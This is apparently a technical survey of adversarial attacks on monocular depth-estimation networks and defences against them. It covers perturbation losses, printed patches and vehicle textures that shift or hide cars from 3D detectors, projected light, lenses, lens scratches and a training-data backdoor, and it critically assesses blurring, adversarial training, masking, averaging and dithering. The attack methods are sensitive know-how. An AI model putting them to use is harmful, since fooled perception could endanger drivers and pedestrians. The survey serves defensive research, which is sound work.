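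The other three attacks use only the encoder. A transformer such as DINOv2 divides the image into small squares and calculates attention weights, which determine how much each square draws on every other. Silva and colleagues multiply the original attention weights by the attacked ones and minimise the sum of the products. This moves attention away from the squares that originally received most of it. Their second loss uses the distance between the original and attacked features. The printed formula minimises this distance too, which would bring the features back together, so its sign is probably wrong.

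Attacks on the encoder alone added about a quarter to a half as much error as DepthPGD. An attacker who knows which public encoder a product uses can therefore do considerable damage without seeing its depth head, if the manufacturer left the encoder unchanged. These attacks were computed on the same encoder that the depth model uses. Silva and colleagues tested transfer between encoders only for matching images with captions, where their attacks succeeded in at most 11% of cases on other models, while their strongest attacks succeeded in over 99% of cases on the original model.

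*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses a similar untargeted attack to test a defence. It also uses DINOv2 with a simple depth head and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the attack takes ten steps of 2/255 on each of 648 NYU images.

Many products may build on the same public encoder and then train it further. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested an attack in that case, for image classification rather than depth. Their perturbation pushes an encoder's features as far as possible from the original ones. It reduced classification accuracy to 0.2% on the public version of DINOv2. Under the same attack, accuracy was still only 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning, which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the rest unchanged, but it was 92.4% after further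 training of all the weights.

If depth networks behave similarly, a perturbation computed on the public DINOv2 model would work on a depth model that keeps the DINOv2 encoder nearly intact, and would mostly fail on one whose training changed the encoder throughout. Its effect on Depth Anything would then depend on how much that model's encoder differs from the original. An attacker would often not need a substitute model, because most foundation models are open source, as Pulfer and colleagues note. Anyone who can download the exact model a product uses has white-box access to it.

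Pulfer and colleagues found that perturbations transferred rarely and inconsistently between different encoders when the average change was about 2.5 brightness steps. At about 6.4 steps, an ordinary attack made using an encoder called iBOT left DINOv2's classification accuracy at 85.5%, while an attack designed to transfer reduced it to 39.2%. Weak transfer in an experiment can therefore be due to a weak attack method. This also applies to the 2020 depth results, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues used an attack designed mainly to transfer between depth networks.

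None of these 2025 experiments removes a chosen object or shifts a scene by a chosen amount. A brief literature search found no digital attack of either kind on Depth Anything. The search did not cover UniDepth, Metric3D (another model that predicts depth in metres) or similar models. It therefore does not show whether any of these models are vulnerable to targeted attacks.

The attack's target must suit the model's output. Scaling the whole scene would be meaningless for a model that predicts only relative depth. Deleting a pedestrian changes the predicted shape of the scene, so that attack could be tried on models that predict relative or absolute depth.

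## Printed patterns, projected light and altered lenses

An attacker who changes the scene or the lens does not need access to the image stream, because the camera captures the altered picture. Such attacks can shift predicted distance. On a real car, a printed patch changed the prediction by almost 8 m on average. There is much less evidence outside simulation that they can remove a car completely, so that the model predicts unbroken road where the car stands.

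### Why a pattern has to work from many viewpoints

A digital perturbation fits one image exactly, whereas a printed pattern has to work in images its designer has never seen, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour, and camera sensors add noise.

Distance alone removes fine detail from the image. With a focal length of 700 pixels, one pixel covers 1 cm of a car's rear at 7 m and 5 cm at 35 m. Detail spread over five by five pixels at 7 m therefore merges into a single pixel at 35 m.

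Designers deal with this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views. If P is the pattern, S a random street scene and t a random change of size, angle and lighting, they look for the P that minimises

average over t and S of loss(f(S with t(P) pasted in))

where f is again the depth network. Each round draws new views and scenes, and the gradient runs back through the simulated view to the pattern. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Suppose that one pattern moves a car by 20 m from one viewpoint and has no effect from nine others, while a second pattern moves it by 8 m from all ten. An attacker who optimised for the first viewpoint alone would choose the first pattern, but its average is only 2 m, so averaging favours the second. The average guarantees nothing for views that the simulation leaves out.

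These patterns also aren't limited to small changes in pixel values. A patch can replace the pixels it covers with any colours a printer can produce. A patch covering a ninth of the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high fills about 0.6% of a KITTI image when the car is 7 m away. The attacker changes far fewer pixels than in a digital attack, but changes each one much more.

### Changing depth where the patch lies

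In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) designed square patches to appear either 3 m or 150 m away, wherever the patches were placed. They attacked two networks trained on KITTI, one by Guo and colleagues and a more complex one by Lee and colleagues. They computed the loss only over the pixels covered by the patch.

In photographs of printed patches, the network by Guo and colleagues predicted the patch area to be nearer or farther as intended, even when the patch was rotated by 15 degrees. The network by Lee and colleagues was less affected. A patch designed to appear 150 m away had almost no effect near the bottom of the image, but near the top its predicted distance came closer to the target. This fits the vertical position cue, since surfaces at the bottom of a street image are usually near.

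One patch could attack both networks if it was optimised on both. But a patch optimised only for Lee and colleagues' network had little effect on the other, although it looked much like the joint patch. Digital perturbations also transferred poorly between networks. The physical evidence consists of example pictures, without error figures or measured camera distances.

The errors stayed close to the patch. To explain this, Yamanaka and colleagues calculated how strongly the patch area could influence the predicted depth at every other pixel, and found influence only nearby. Their formula sums the gradients over the patch before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative influences cancel. It therefore measures the response to a uniform change in brightness, and a pattern designed to affect more distant pixels might still succeed.

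### Hiding a car from a 3D detector

*Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) presents patches designed to make the whole object appear farther away. The attack minimises the average of (1 / predicted depth)² over the object mask. A pixel predicted at 10 m contributes 0.01 before averaging and a pixel at 20 m contributes 0.0025, so doubling the distance achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction. The loss contains no target distance, so the attacker cannot choose how far away the object appears.

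To simulate views, they pasted a photographed object into KITTI scenes and set its vertical position in the image to match its size. The optimisation also selected where on the object the pattern would be most effective, and a style-transfer method made the pattern look rusty or dirty. The table shows the mean change in predicted distance, in metres, over 100 simulated scenes with the object 7 m away.

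| Object | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | Manydepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 16.8 | 15.2 | 6.3 |
| Pedestrian | 14.1 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| Traffic barrier | 8.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The patch covered a ninth of the car's rear but apparently about a third of the pedestrian, so the figures are not evidence that a person's predicted distance is as easy to shift as a car's. With patches of equal size on Monodepth2, the error ranged from 3.2 to 15.0 m depending on which of nine fixed areas of the car the patch covered.

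The new loss spread the effect over more of the car. With the patch in the best fixed area, the share of the car's pixels whose predicted depth shifted by at least 10 m rose from 23% to 52% when the loss covered the whole car. It reached 65% when the optimisation also chose the area. About a third of the pixels still shifted by less than 10 m, so even in simulation the patch distorted the car more than it erased it. In another simulation, with cars 7 to 35 m away, the mean depth error stayed above 3 m and was largest for near cars. Averaging over simulated views raised the mean error by about 41%.

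Cheng and colleagues then put a printed patch on a real car and filmed it on three routes, for a little over four minutes in total. The mean depth error was 7.8 m, against 0.6 m in similar drives without the patch. They also converted each depth map into a lidar-like cloud of 3D points and ran PointPillars, an object detector for such data, on the result. PointPillars detected the unaltered car in 90.7% of 1,291 frames and the car with the patch in 5.2% of 1,278. In simulation, the patch hid the car from PointPillars in 93% to 98% of scenes, depending on the depth network.

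A detector of this kind can miss a car even when the attack doesn't cleanly remove it from the depth map. If some of the car's pixels stay at 7 m and others scatter to 20 or 30 m, the points no longer form the shape of a car. But PointPillars received only the false depth, so the result is weak evidence about detectors that work directly on the camera image.

The drives are the strongest physical evidence in this field, but their 1,278 frames amount to far fewer independent tests because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. No drive used an ordinary sticker of the same size, so the results do not show how much of the effect came from the computed pattern. The error formula compares the same scene with and without the patch. Separate drives cannot provide identical scenes, and the paper does not explain what served as the reference.

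### Extending the effect beyond the patch

Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *APARATE*, changed the loss to spread the error over the whole object:

loss = (error under the patch)² + error on the rest of the object

Depth is on a scale from 0 to 1, so squaring the errors makes small ones count for less. Once the error under the patch has fallen to 0.2, a further reduction there lowers the loss less than half as much as an equal reduction elsewhere on the object. The optimisation therefore increasingly reduces error on the parts of the object outside the patch. An object detector located cars, pedestrians and cyclists at various distances in KITTI images, and the method pasted the patch onto each.

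The follow-up, *SSAP*, by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2024), compares losses on Monodepth2. The combined loss raised the mean error from 0.24 to 0.55 and the share of affected pixels from 53% to 99%. The patch also worked on MIMDepth, a transformer-based network, where it caused an error of 0.59. All these measurements come from digitally pasted patches, although both papers present the method as a physical attack.

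They convert these errors to distances unreliably, because they read an error in normalised disparity as a percentage increase in distance. An error of 0.55 is taken to move a car from 20 m to 31 m, and an error of 0.59 to move one from 90 m to 143.1 m. Normalised disparity is 1 at the nearest point in the image and 0 at the farthest. If the nearest surface is 5 m away and the farthest has almost no disparity, a car at 20 m has a value of about 5/20, or 0.25, and a car at 90 m about 0.06, so neither value can fall by 0.55.

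The two papers also disagree about what the figures cover. *APARATE* reports an error of 0.55 for near objects and 0.23 for far ones, while *SSAP* reports 0.55 for all objects. Both papers also report a mean squared error of 0.49, which *SSAP* defines over all pixels. Cars that fill a tenth of the image could contribute at most 0.10 to such an average, so either the calculation covered only the objects, or the patch disrupted the rest of the depth map too.

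### Covering the whole vehicle

A camera can see a flat patch only from some directions. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced 3D²Fool, which covers an entire vehicle with one repeated pattern. They optimised the pattern in the driving simulator Carla, with the camera 3 to 15 m away at any angle and with simulated glare, shadow, rain and fog. The next table gives the mean error, in metres, of four networks on 6,124 simulated images.

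| Surface of the vehicle | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | Manydepth | Robustdepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Random colours | 3.07 | 2.83 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| Best earlier patch, repeated | 6.88 | 6.05 | 3.13 | 0.95 |
| 3D²Fool | 12.75 | 10.31 | 6.78 | 2.24 |

The random colours, which serve as a control, caused about a quarter of the error on Monodepth2, so unusual paint alone does not explain the result. Robustdepth, whose training included simulated bad weather, was much less affected than the other networks. The predicted distance shifted by 10 m or more for only 3% of the vehicle's pixels, compared with about half on Monodepth2. The claim that vehicles vanish completely therefore describes the attack's most successful images rather than its average result.

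The error exceeded 20 m from some angles, but fell when little of the pattern was visible and generally decreased with distance. The same pattern caused errors of 15.1 m on buses, 14.1 m on trucks and 8.4 m on pedestrians. Zheng and colleagues also found that varying the pattern's placement on the bodywork in simulation increased the error more than varying the weather and light. On Monodepth2, the error was 7.7 m with neither variation, 8.2 m with varied weather and light, 11.1 m with varied placement, and 12.75 m with both.

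The earlier patches were at a disadvantage in this test because they were designed for one flat area, not for repetition over a curved body. Rankings of such methods also depend heavily on the test. The patch by Yamanaka and colleagues did more damage here than the one by Cheng and colleagues, whereas Guesmi and colleagues had found the opposite.

Zheng and colleagues tested the pattern physically by sticking printed versions on 1:24 scale model cars and taking 300 photographs with a phone. The mean error on Monodepth2 was 10.2 m outdoors and 10.7 m indoors, against about 1.1 m without the pattern. These errors are in the network's output, not distances in the room. A model car 40 cm from the camera looks like a full-size car at 9.6 m, so a 10 m error in the depth map corresponds to about 42 cm in the room. The test shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed,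 but not that it would work on a moving car in traffic.

### Projected light

Projected light leaves no mark on the object, but it can only make a surface brighter. Kusakabe and colleagues tested it on a 1:12 model of an indoor scene. Their target depth map was the scene without the object, so they aimed at removal in the stricter sense. They measured how much of the object remained as

presence = |attacked depth − background| / |original depth − background|

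averaged over the object, where 1 means fully present and 0 means gone. If a locker stands 1 m in front of a wall, a presence of 0.3 means that the prediction is still about 30 cm from the wall on average.

Most of the tests used an older indoor network. Almost all of a sofa disappeared, leaving one armrest that received no light, and half of a gas stove vanished. On the small version of Depth Anything V2, most of a locker merged with the wall behind it, with a presence of 0.31. This is a rare physical removal test on a depth foundation model, but it covers only one object in one scene.

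A pattern that erased half of the locker in simulation had a much weaker effect when projected in the real scene. Searching with the real projector and camera avoided this problem, but the search on Depth Anything V2 took 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or 54,400 projections. The object had to stay still throughout, and the light was plainly visible.

### Lenses in front of the camera

*Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* tests an attack that alters one camera's view by placing an extra lens close to the camera's own. A concave lens makes objects look smaller, which should increase their predicted distance, and a convex lens should do the reverse. The attacker doesn't need any knowledge of the network.

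It does assume that predicted distance follows an object's size in the image, which van Dijk and de Croon had found to be only partly true of Monodepth. The simulations with Monodepth2 can be used to check this assumption. The last column shows the distance implied by size alone.

| Simulated change | Prediction before | Prediction after | Implied by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image cropped to 80% | 21.1 m | 16.4 m | 16.9 m |
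| Whole image cropped to 60% | 21.1 m | 14.0 m | 12.6 m |
| Part of the image enlarged 2 times | 24.7 m | 17.3 m | 12.3 m |
| Part of the image enlarged 3 times | 24.7 m | 11.4 m | 8.2 m |
| Part of the image shrunk to 80% | 14.0 m | 14.3 m | 17.5 m |
| Part of the image shrunk to 60% | 14.0 m | 14.8 m | 23.3 m |

Cropping the whole image changed the predicted distance by close to the amount expected from the size rule, probably because cropping also moves a car's tyres farther from the horizon, so its position and size imply the same distance. Shrinking only part of the image had almost no effect. A small concave lens that covers one car may therefore fail to increase the car's predicted distance.

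The physical tests used a phone and a camera on a test vehicle, with a car 6, 9 or 12 m away. For concave lenses, the paper reports an average error of 11.5% between the predicted distance and the false distance given by the lens formula. Predictions made without a lens differ from the same false distances by 12.7% on average, so the lenses reduced the error only slightly. The phone at 12 m did better, with an error of 4.1% compared with 9.9% without a lens, and its largest shift in predicted distance was from 12.7 m to 16.7 m. With the vehicle's camera at 6 m, the lenses increased the error.

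With convex lenses, the predicted distances differed from the calculated ones by 29.8%, even after the paper left out cases in which an object detector failed to detect the car. In one phone test, a lens that should have made a car at 12 m appear at 10.5 m made it appear at 14.9 m. Blur is a likely cause, because the camera cannot focus properly through the extra lens and around it at the same time.

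He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, studied scratches on a camera's lens or cover. When a headlight or bright reflection shines through a scratch, it produces a streak across the image, and a streak near a vehicle can change the vehicle's predicted distance. Without such light, the image looks normal. On nuScenes, another collection of driving scenes, the predicted distances of target vehicles fell by up to 32% or rose by up to 36%. At those extremes, a car at 20 m would be placed at 13.6 m or 27.2 m.

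A scratch stays the same from frame to frame, so its design has to work over a whole sequence of images. He and colleagues found that the design also worked on new scenes and vehicles if the target appeared in a similar part of the image. Physical tests with acrylic and glass covers produced depth errors well above the normal variation.

### Poisoned training data

*BadDepth* (2025) describes a backdoor attack, which corrupts the network's training, whereas all the attacks above exploit an honestly trained network. The attacker can, for example, add training images in which objects carry a chosen mark and pair them with depth maps that show only the background in their place. The network learns to remove marked objects and otherwise behaves normally.

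The mark can be simple, because the network has learned to respond to it and the attacker does not have to search for a weakness. It has no special effect on a network trained on clean data. Testing on ordinary images is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, since they do not contain the mark.

### Visibility, access and precision

Physical attacks differ from changes to an image file in how visible they are to people, what the attacker needs access to, and how closely the false scene matches what the attacker intended.

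| Method | What the attacker has to reach | What people can see | Control over the false depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Image stream and network | Almost nothing at the 0.02 limit | Chosen depth map, often within a few per cent |
| Patch or full texture | Object's surface and a copy of the network | A sticker or a strange paint job | A chosen depth at the patch, or a general shift |
| Projected light | View of the object and the network's depth maps | A bright pattern | Partial match with the background |
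| Extra lens | Vehicle's camera | A device at the camera | Loose match with a formula |
| Scratch | Vehicle's camera and a similar network | Apparent wear, sometimes a streak | Nearer or farther |
| Poisoned data | Training data | A mark on the object | Set by the false training maps |

Unlike a lens or scratch, which affects only the vehicle that carries it, a patch or texture affects every vulnerable vehicle that passes. The pattern can also be placed near the target instead of on it. AdvRM, an attack described by He and colleagues, disguises the pattern as a road marking, which partly answers Wong and colleagues' question about whether a billboard could hide a car.

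An attacker who uses patches or textures does not need access to the image stream, but still needs a suitable network to optimise them against. All the patches and textures above came from white-box optimisation, and Zheng and colleagues leave transfer to unknown networks for future work. A driver or pedestrian could also notice most of these patterns. The rusty style makes a patch look more ordinary, but Cheng and colleagues did not ask people whether they noticed it on a car.

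The loss in precision is larger still. Wong and colleagues measured how closely the attacked depth map matched a chosen target. The patch and texture studies mainly report how far an object's predicted distance shifted, not how well the result matches a planned scene, and their loss functions don't penalize errors outside the object. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants a car to seem farther away, but one who wants a believable empty road would also need the depths along the car's edges and on the road around it to fit. None of these studies measures that on a full-size car.

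## Defences and how they were tested

An attacker computes a perturbation for one particular network, so it usually loses strength if engineers then blur the images or retrain the network, even if the new system is just as easy to attack. Testing with old perturbations can therefore show that a defence fails, but not that it works. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, which the attacker recomputes with knowledge of the defence. Among the defences below, adversarial training has passed the hardest test on street scenes, though mostly for one car.

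### Blurring the image

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This mostly cancels out fine patterns of alternating brighter and darker changes, while cars and kerbs remain visible. Wong and colleagues computed their scaling perturbations as usual, blurred the attacked images and ran Monodepth2 on them.

Attacks on blurred images, with a perturbation limit of 0.02, aimed to shift predicted distances by 10%. The predictions ended about 3% from their targets, compared with less than 0.5% without blurring. If they fell short by the full 3%, about 70% of the shift remained. Attacks on unblurred images were equally accurate with a limit of 0.002, so an attacker could make up for the blur by using a limit ten times as large.

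This attack was not adaptive, because it optimised the perturbation without the blur. An attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the optimisation and minimise the loss on the blurred image. Blurring is a weighted average, so the attacker can easily compute gradients through it.

The invented predictor from the discussion of scaling shows how much this could matter. Suppose its weights are all the same size but have unrelated signs, and the blur averages each colour value with its eight neighbours. Blurring reduces the shift caused by the original pattern from 2.2 m to about 0.25 m. If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change in the pattern according to the combined weight of the nine values that the blur mixes, the surface moves by about 0.6 m, so the blur helps less than the first test suggests.

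### Training on attacked images

Wong and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They computed scaling perturbations for the KITTI training images and trained Monodepth2 to predict the same depth with and without them:

loss = |f(x) − f(x + v)| / f(x)

The table shows how close the attack came to its targets afterwards. The last column assumes that the whole error is a shortfall.

| Perturbation limit | Intended shift | Error against the target | Car at 20 m, to appear farther away |
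|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5% | about 3% | 20.4 m instead of 21 m |
| 0.002 | 10% | about 7% | 20.5 m instead of 22 m |
| 0.02 | 5% | about 2% | 20.6 m instead of 21 m |
| 0.02 | 10% | about 5% | 20.9 m instead of 22 m |

The third row corrects a probable misprint in the supplement, which gives errors of both 5% and 2% for a shift of "±10%" at the 0.02 limit. The 2% almost certainly belongs to ±5%.

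At the larger limit, about half of a 10% shift therefore remained. Training was clearly better than blurring at this limit, but the two were about equally effective at 0.002. Wong and colleagues do not report how the training affected accuracy on unaltered images.

They also do not say whether they recomputed the attacks on the retrained network. The training must have used perturbations prepared in advance, because it took only about four hours. At 12 seconds each, that is enough time to compute 1,200 perturbations, and the training set has 22,600 image pairs. Adversarial training normally recomputes the attack as the network changes, so that the network keeps learning from its current weaknesses, but here it could learn only from those of the original network.

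The training did not stop the attack. If Wong and colleagues also reused old perturbations for the test, a new attack would probably recover more of the shift, but if they recomputed them, the table already shows the effect of an adaptive attack.

### Hardening a network against patches

Adversarial training needs a correct answer for each attacked image, but networks that learn from stereo pairs have no true depth to use. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, use the second view instead:

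1. Paste a photograph of a car into both images of a stereo pair, as if it stood 5 to 10 m away.
2. Attack the car in the first image so that it looks farther away. The attack may change up to a tenth of the car's pixels by any amount, much like a patch.
3. Predict depth from the attacked image.
4. Use this depth to rebuild the first image from the second, unattacked one.
5. Compare the result with the first image as it was before the attack, and update the network to reduce the difference.

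With a baseline of 0.54 m and a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 7 m away has a disparity of 54 pixels. If the attack moves its predicted distance to 14 m, the disparity falls to 27 pixels, so step 4 takes colours 27 pixels away from the right place. The rebuilt car looks distorted, and correcting the depth removes the distortion.

The next table gives the average change in the car's predicted distance, in metres, over 100 street scenes. Cheng and colleagues computed white-box attacks separately for the original Monodepth2 and the hardened version, so these attacks were adaptive.

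| Attack on the car | Original network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a tenth of the pixels, by any amount | 6.08 | 0.25 |
| Up to a third of the pixels, by any amount | 9.99 | 0.52 |
| All pixels, by up to 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 |
| All pixels, by up to 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 |
| Patch covering a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 |

Accuracy on unaltered KITTI images fell slightly. The mean error rose from 2.13 to 2.16 m, and the RMSE rose by 4%, from 4.63 to 4.82 m. On a second network, DepthHints, both measures rose by about 5%. Hardening Monodepth2 from scratch made it more robust than adjusting the finished network did, but raised its mean error to 2.47 m, 16% above the original.

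A simpler method uses the original network's predictions on unattacked images as the correct answers. It left an error of 0.94 m under the first attack in the table, almost four times that of the method based on the second view.

Both the training and these attacks used the same black car. When Cheng and colleagues attacked other objects, the defence still helped, but less:

| Object | Original network | Hardened network | Share of error left |
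|---|---|---|---|
| Black BMW, used in training | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 4% |
| Blue Toyota | 4.26 m | 0.65 m | 15% |
| Grey Volvo | 6.38 m | 1.57 m | 25% |
| White Subaru | 4.26 m | 1.41 m | 33% |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m | 36% |

The main result, a fall from 6.08 to 0.25 m, therefore overstates the protection for objects the network has not trained on. The comparison did not include a pedestrian. Training on a wider range of objects might narrow the gap.

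The strength of the attacks is also uncertain. Those that could change every pixel took only ten steps, while Wong and colleagues used 500. Cheng and colleagues later added APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, and claim that attacks with a limit of 0.1 caused less than 1 m of error on the hardened network, which conflicts with the 1.53 m in their main results. If APGD did less damage than the simpler attack, it probably did not find the strongest perturbation.

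These errors also compare each network's prediction for the attacked car with its own prediction for the unaltered car. A network that placed every car at 12 m, attacked or not, would have an error of zero. The accuracy test on ordinary KITTI images makes such a failure unlikely, but it does not measure accuracy on the pasted objects.

The physical test used a printed patch on a moving car. In the pictures, the patch leaves a hole in the original network's depth map but not in the hardened network's. Cheng and colleagues give no error figures for these drives and do not mention making a new patch for the hardened network. They argue that digital attacks are stronger than printed ones, so a network that resists digital attacks will also resist printed ones on the road. This is plausible for similar cars and viewpoints, but the results for other objects show that it may not hold for everything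 on the road.

The pasted training images might also have looked too artificial to prepare a network for real streets. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), an extended version of the work, reports a survey in which 100 people gave the images an average score of 7.7 out of 10 for overall quality.

### Masking unnecessary pixels

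Hu and Okatani removed most of an attack's damage with a mask computed from the unaltered image, which is unavailable to a network under attack. When they computed the mask from the attacked image instead, the attack distorted the mask too.

The proposed defence leaves the depth network unchanged and trains the second network, which produces the mask, to resist attacks. In about half of the training rounds, this second network receives an attacked image, with a randomly chosen limit of 0.01 to 0.3 and one to ten attack steps. It learns to produce masks that let the depth network predict the true depth. The table gives the RMSE in metres on indoor photographs under ten-step attacks.

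| Method | No attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original depth network | 0.555 | 1.792 | 2.107 |
| With hardened mask | 0.615 | 0.655 | 0.703 |
| Adversarially trained depth network, no mask | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.798 |

The hardened mask raised the error on unaltered images by 11%, about half as much as adversarial training did. Under attack, the error with the mask was about a third of the original network's.

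All these perturbations targeted the original depth network. The adversarially trained network did slightly better on images attacked at the 0.1 limit than on unaltered ones, which shows how poorly suited the perturbations were to it. The comparison therefore does not show which method would better withstand an adaptive attack.

An attacker who knows the defence can easily treat the mask and depth networks as one and follow the gradient through both. When Hu and Okatani tried a one-step attack of this kind on the unhardened mask, it brought back nearly all the damage. They do not report this test for the hardened mask, and they limit their claim to attackers who know the depth network but not the defence.

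### Averaging shifted copies

Some defences need no training. The method in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* shifts copies of the image by a few pixels in different directions, computes the network's internal features for each copy, realigns these features and averages them. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, there are 7 × 7 = 49 copies.

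The idea is that a perturbation depends on exact pixel positions, so it disturbs each copy differently, while the scene stays the same. If the disturbances in N copies are unrelated, averaging reduces them by a factor of √N, so nine copies would leave a third of the disturbance and 49 would leave a seventh.

The depth results are much weaker than this. On indoor photographs, an attack with a limit of 8/255 raised the RMSE of a depth network built on the base version of DINOv2 from 0.396 to 0.645 m. Averaging reduced it to 0.564 m, removing about a third of the added error. On the large version, averaging reduced the RMSE from 0.588 to 0.573 m, removing only 7% of the added error. The paper's summary highlights a 68% recovery, but that figure is for squared relative error on the base version. That measure gives large errors more weight, so averaging may mainly have corrected the worst pixels.

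The attack was also weak. It raised the RMSE by about 0.25 m on the base version, whereas Silva and colleagues raised it by about 2.1 m on a smaller DINOv2 model with the same limit. The defence removed only part of the damage from this weak attack, so it may offer little protection against a strong one.

The main text includes an adaptive attack on image classifiers, in which the attacker followed the gradients through all the shifted copies. This reduced accuracy from 56.1% to 53.6% under a 20-step attack, compared with 48.2% without averaging, so about two-thirds of the benefit of averaging remained. But these classifiers had already undergone adversarial training, so the result is weak evidence of how well averaging would protect an ordinary depth network.

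The paper calls adaptive attacks impractical on standard hardware because memory use rises to 10.6 GB for one image. This is weak protection, because an attacker can process the copies one at a time and add up their gradients, which takes longer but needs much less memory.

### Dithering

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) reduce each colour channel to a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. They use Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds each pixel to the nearest allowed level and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, so the average brightness of an area stays nearly the same.

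A simplified version passes each pixel's whole rounding error to the next pixel in the row. Suppose every pixel has a brightness of 100 and the allowed levels are 0, 128 and 255. The first pixel becomes 128, which is 28 too bright, so the second starts at 72 and also becomes 128. The third then starts at 44 and becomes 0. The next two become 128, and the average of the five is 102. If an attacker adds 3 to the first pixel, all five results stay the same. The added 3 remains only in the rounding error until it pushes a later pixel across a rounding threshold.

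The table shows the RMSE in metres on indoor photographs for a depth network built on the small version of DINOv2. The attacks took 50 steps with a perturbation limit of 3/255. PGD is the basic iterative attack. SIA averages its gradients over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the image, so that its perturbation still works after image processing.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | SIA | SIA with knowledge of dithering |
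|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 | – |
| Blur only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Three levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Three levels, then blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Four levels | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 1.40 |

Dithering to three levels removed most of the damage and raised the error on unaltered images by only 7%. Adding blur to the dithering lowered the error under SIA from 0.87 to 0.80 m but raised it under PGD from 0.64 to 0.71 m, and the error on unaltered images was 24% higher than with no defence. Blur alone raised the error on unaltered images just as much. The tests by Wong and colleagues lacked this last figure, though the one given here comes from a different network and an indoor dataset.

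Rounding pixel values hinders attacks that rely on gradients. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and does not show the attacker how to change the pixel. The informed attack by Belousov and colleagues avoids this problem by rounding the image when running the network but calculating the gradient as if the image had not been rounded. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2018 warning by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that defences which process the image often work by obscuring gradients and may not make the network truly robust.

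This is a real attempt at an adaptive attack on depth estimation, but it may not be a strong one. As described, it imitates the rounding but not the blur that follows. Against rounding to three levels with blur, it did slightly less damage than the uninformed attack (0.79 m compared with 0.80 m), although an attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as much damage, since they can always use the uninformed attack. When the attack rounded the image at every step, it became so weak that even an undefended classifier kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under the uninformed attack.

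Belousov and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they claim that dithering holds up under worst-case conditions. An attack that included the blur and averaged over several rounding patterns would be a better test.

The averaging and dithering results come from untargeted attacks on indoor photographs, so they do not show whether either defence would restore a pedestrian that an attack had removed from the depth map of a street scene.

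### Comparing the depth map with other measurements

A vehicle could also check the network's output against other frames, cameras or sensors without changing the network. The defence experiments above did not test such checks, so the estimates below show only what is geometrically possible, not how often a real system would detect an attack.

One check uses the camera's movement. Suppose the vehicle advances 1 m between frames and a stationary post stands 20 m ahead and 2 m to the side. With a focal length of 700 pixels, the post should move from 70 pixels off the image centre to 73.7. If an attack has changed the post's predicted distance to 100 m, the depth map implies a movement of only 0.7 pixels. The 3-pixel mismatch is large enough to notice on a surface with clear detail.

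The check is weakest for objects directly ahead, which are the most dangerous. A post directly ahead barely moves in the image, whatever its distance. A car ahead driving at the same speed as the camera doesn't move in the image at all, so a simple check that assumes a stationary scene would wrongly confirm that it is extremely far away. Comparing predictions over time could still reveal an object that vanishes in some frames and returns in others.

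A second camera avoids the problem of movement because both pictures show the same moment. With a baseline of 0.54 m, a car at 12 m has a disparity of 31.5 pixels. If an attack blends it into a background at 32 m, the depth map implies a disparity of 11.8 pixels, a mismatch of almost 20. Matching the two images directly would still reveal this mismatch if the attack used a printed patch, because the patch appears in both images and its disparity gives the car's true distance. But shifting a car's predicted distance from 20 to 22 m changes the implied disparity by only 1.7 pixels, and a 10% shift at 76 m changes it by less than half a pixel.

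The matching method matters because stereo networks are also vulnerable. In tests of the averaging defence, a digital attack with a limit of 0.02 caused large disparity errors at almost every pixel of a stereo network's output. With averaging, 96% of the pixels still had large errors.

Lidar and radar do not depend on the camera image, so lidar returns from a pedestrian at 12 m would contradict a depth map that shows open road there. Radar can do the same if it picks up the pedestrian, but it usually locates objects less precisely from side to side. Cheng and colleagues cite attacks on lidar too, which send it false signals or use specially shaped objects to mislead the software that interprets its data. Their own work focuses on vehicles that rely on cameras alone, which cannot check predicted depth against lidar or radar.

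Any such check also has to tolerate the model's ordinary errors. Monodepth2 has an average relative error of 10.6% on unaltered KITTI images, so an alarm that tolerates ordinary errors at single pixels would also miss a 10% shift. Comparing the whole map with lidar works better for scaling attacks, because ordinary errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, while the attack shifts all the depths in the same direction. Detecting a removed pedestrian requires comparing small regions instead, since a few wrong pixels barely change an average over the whole image.

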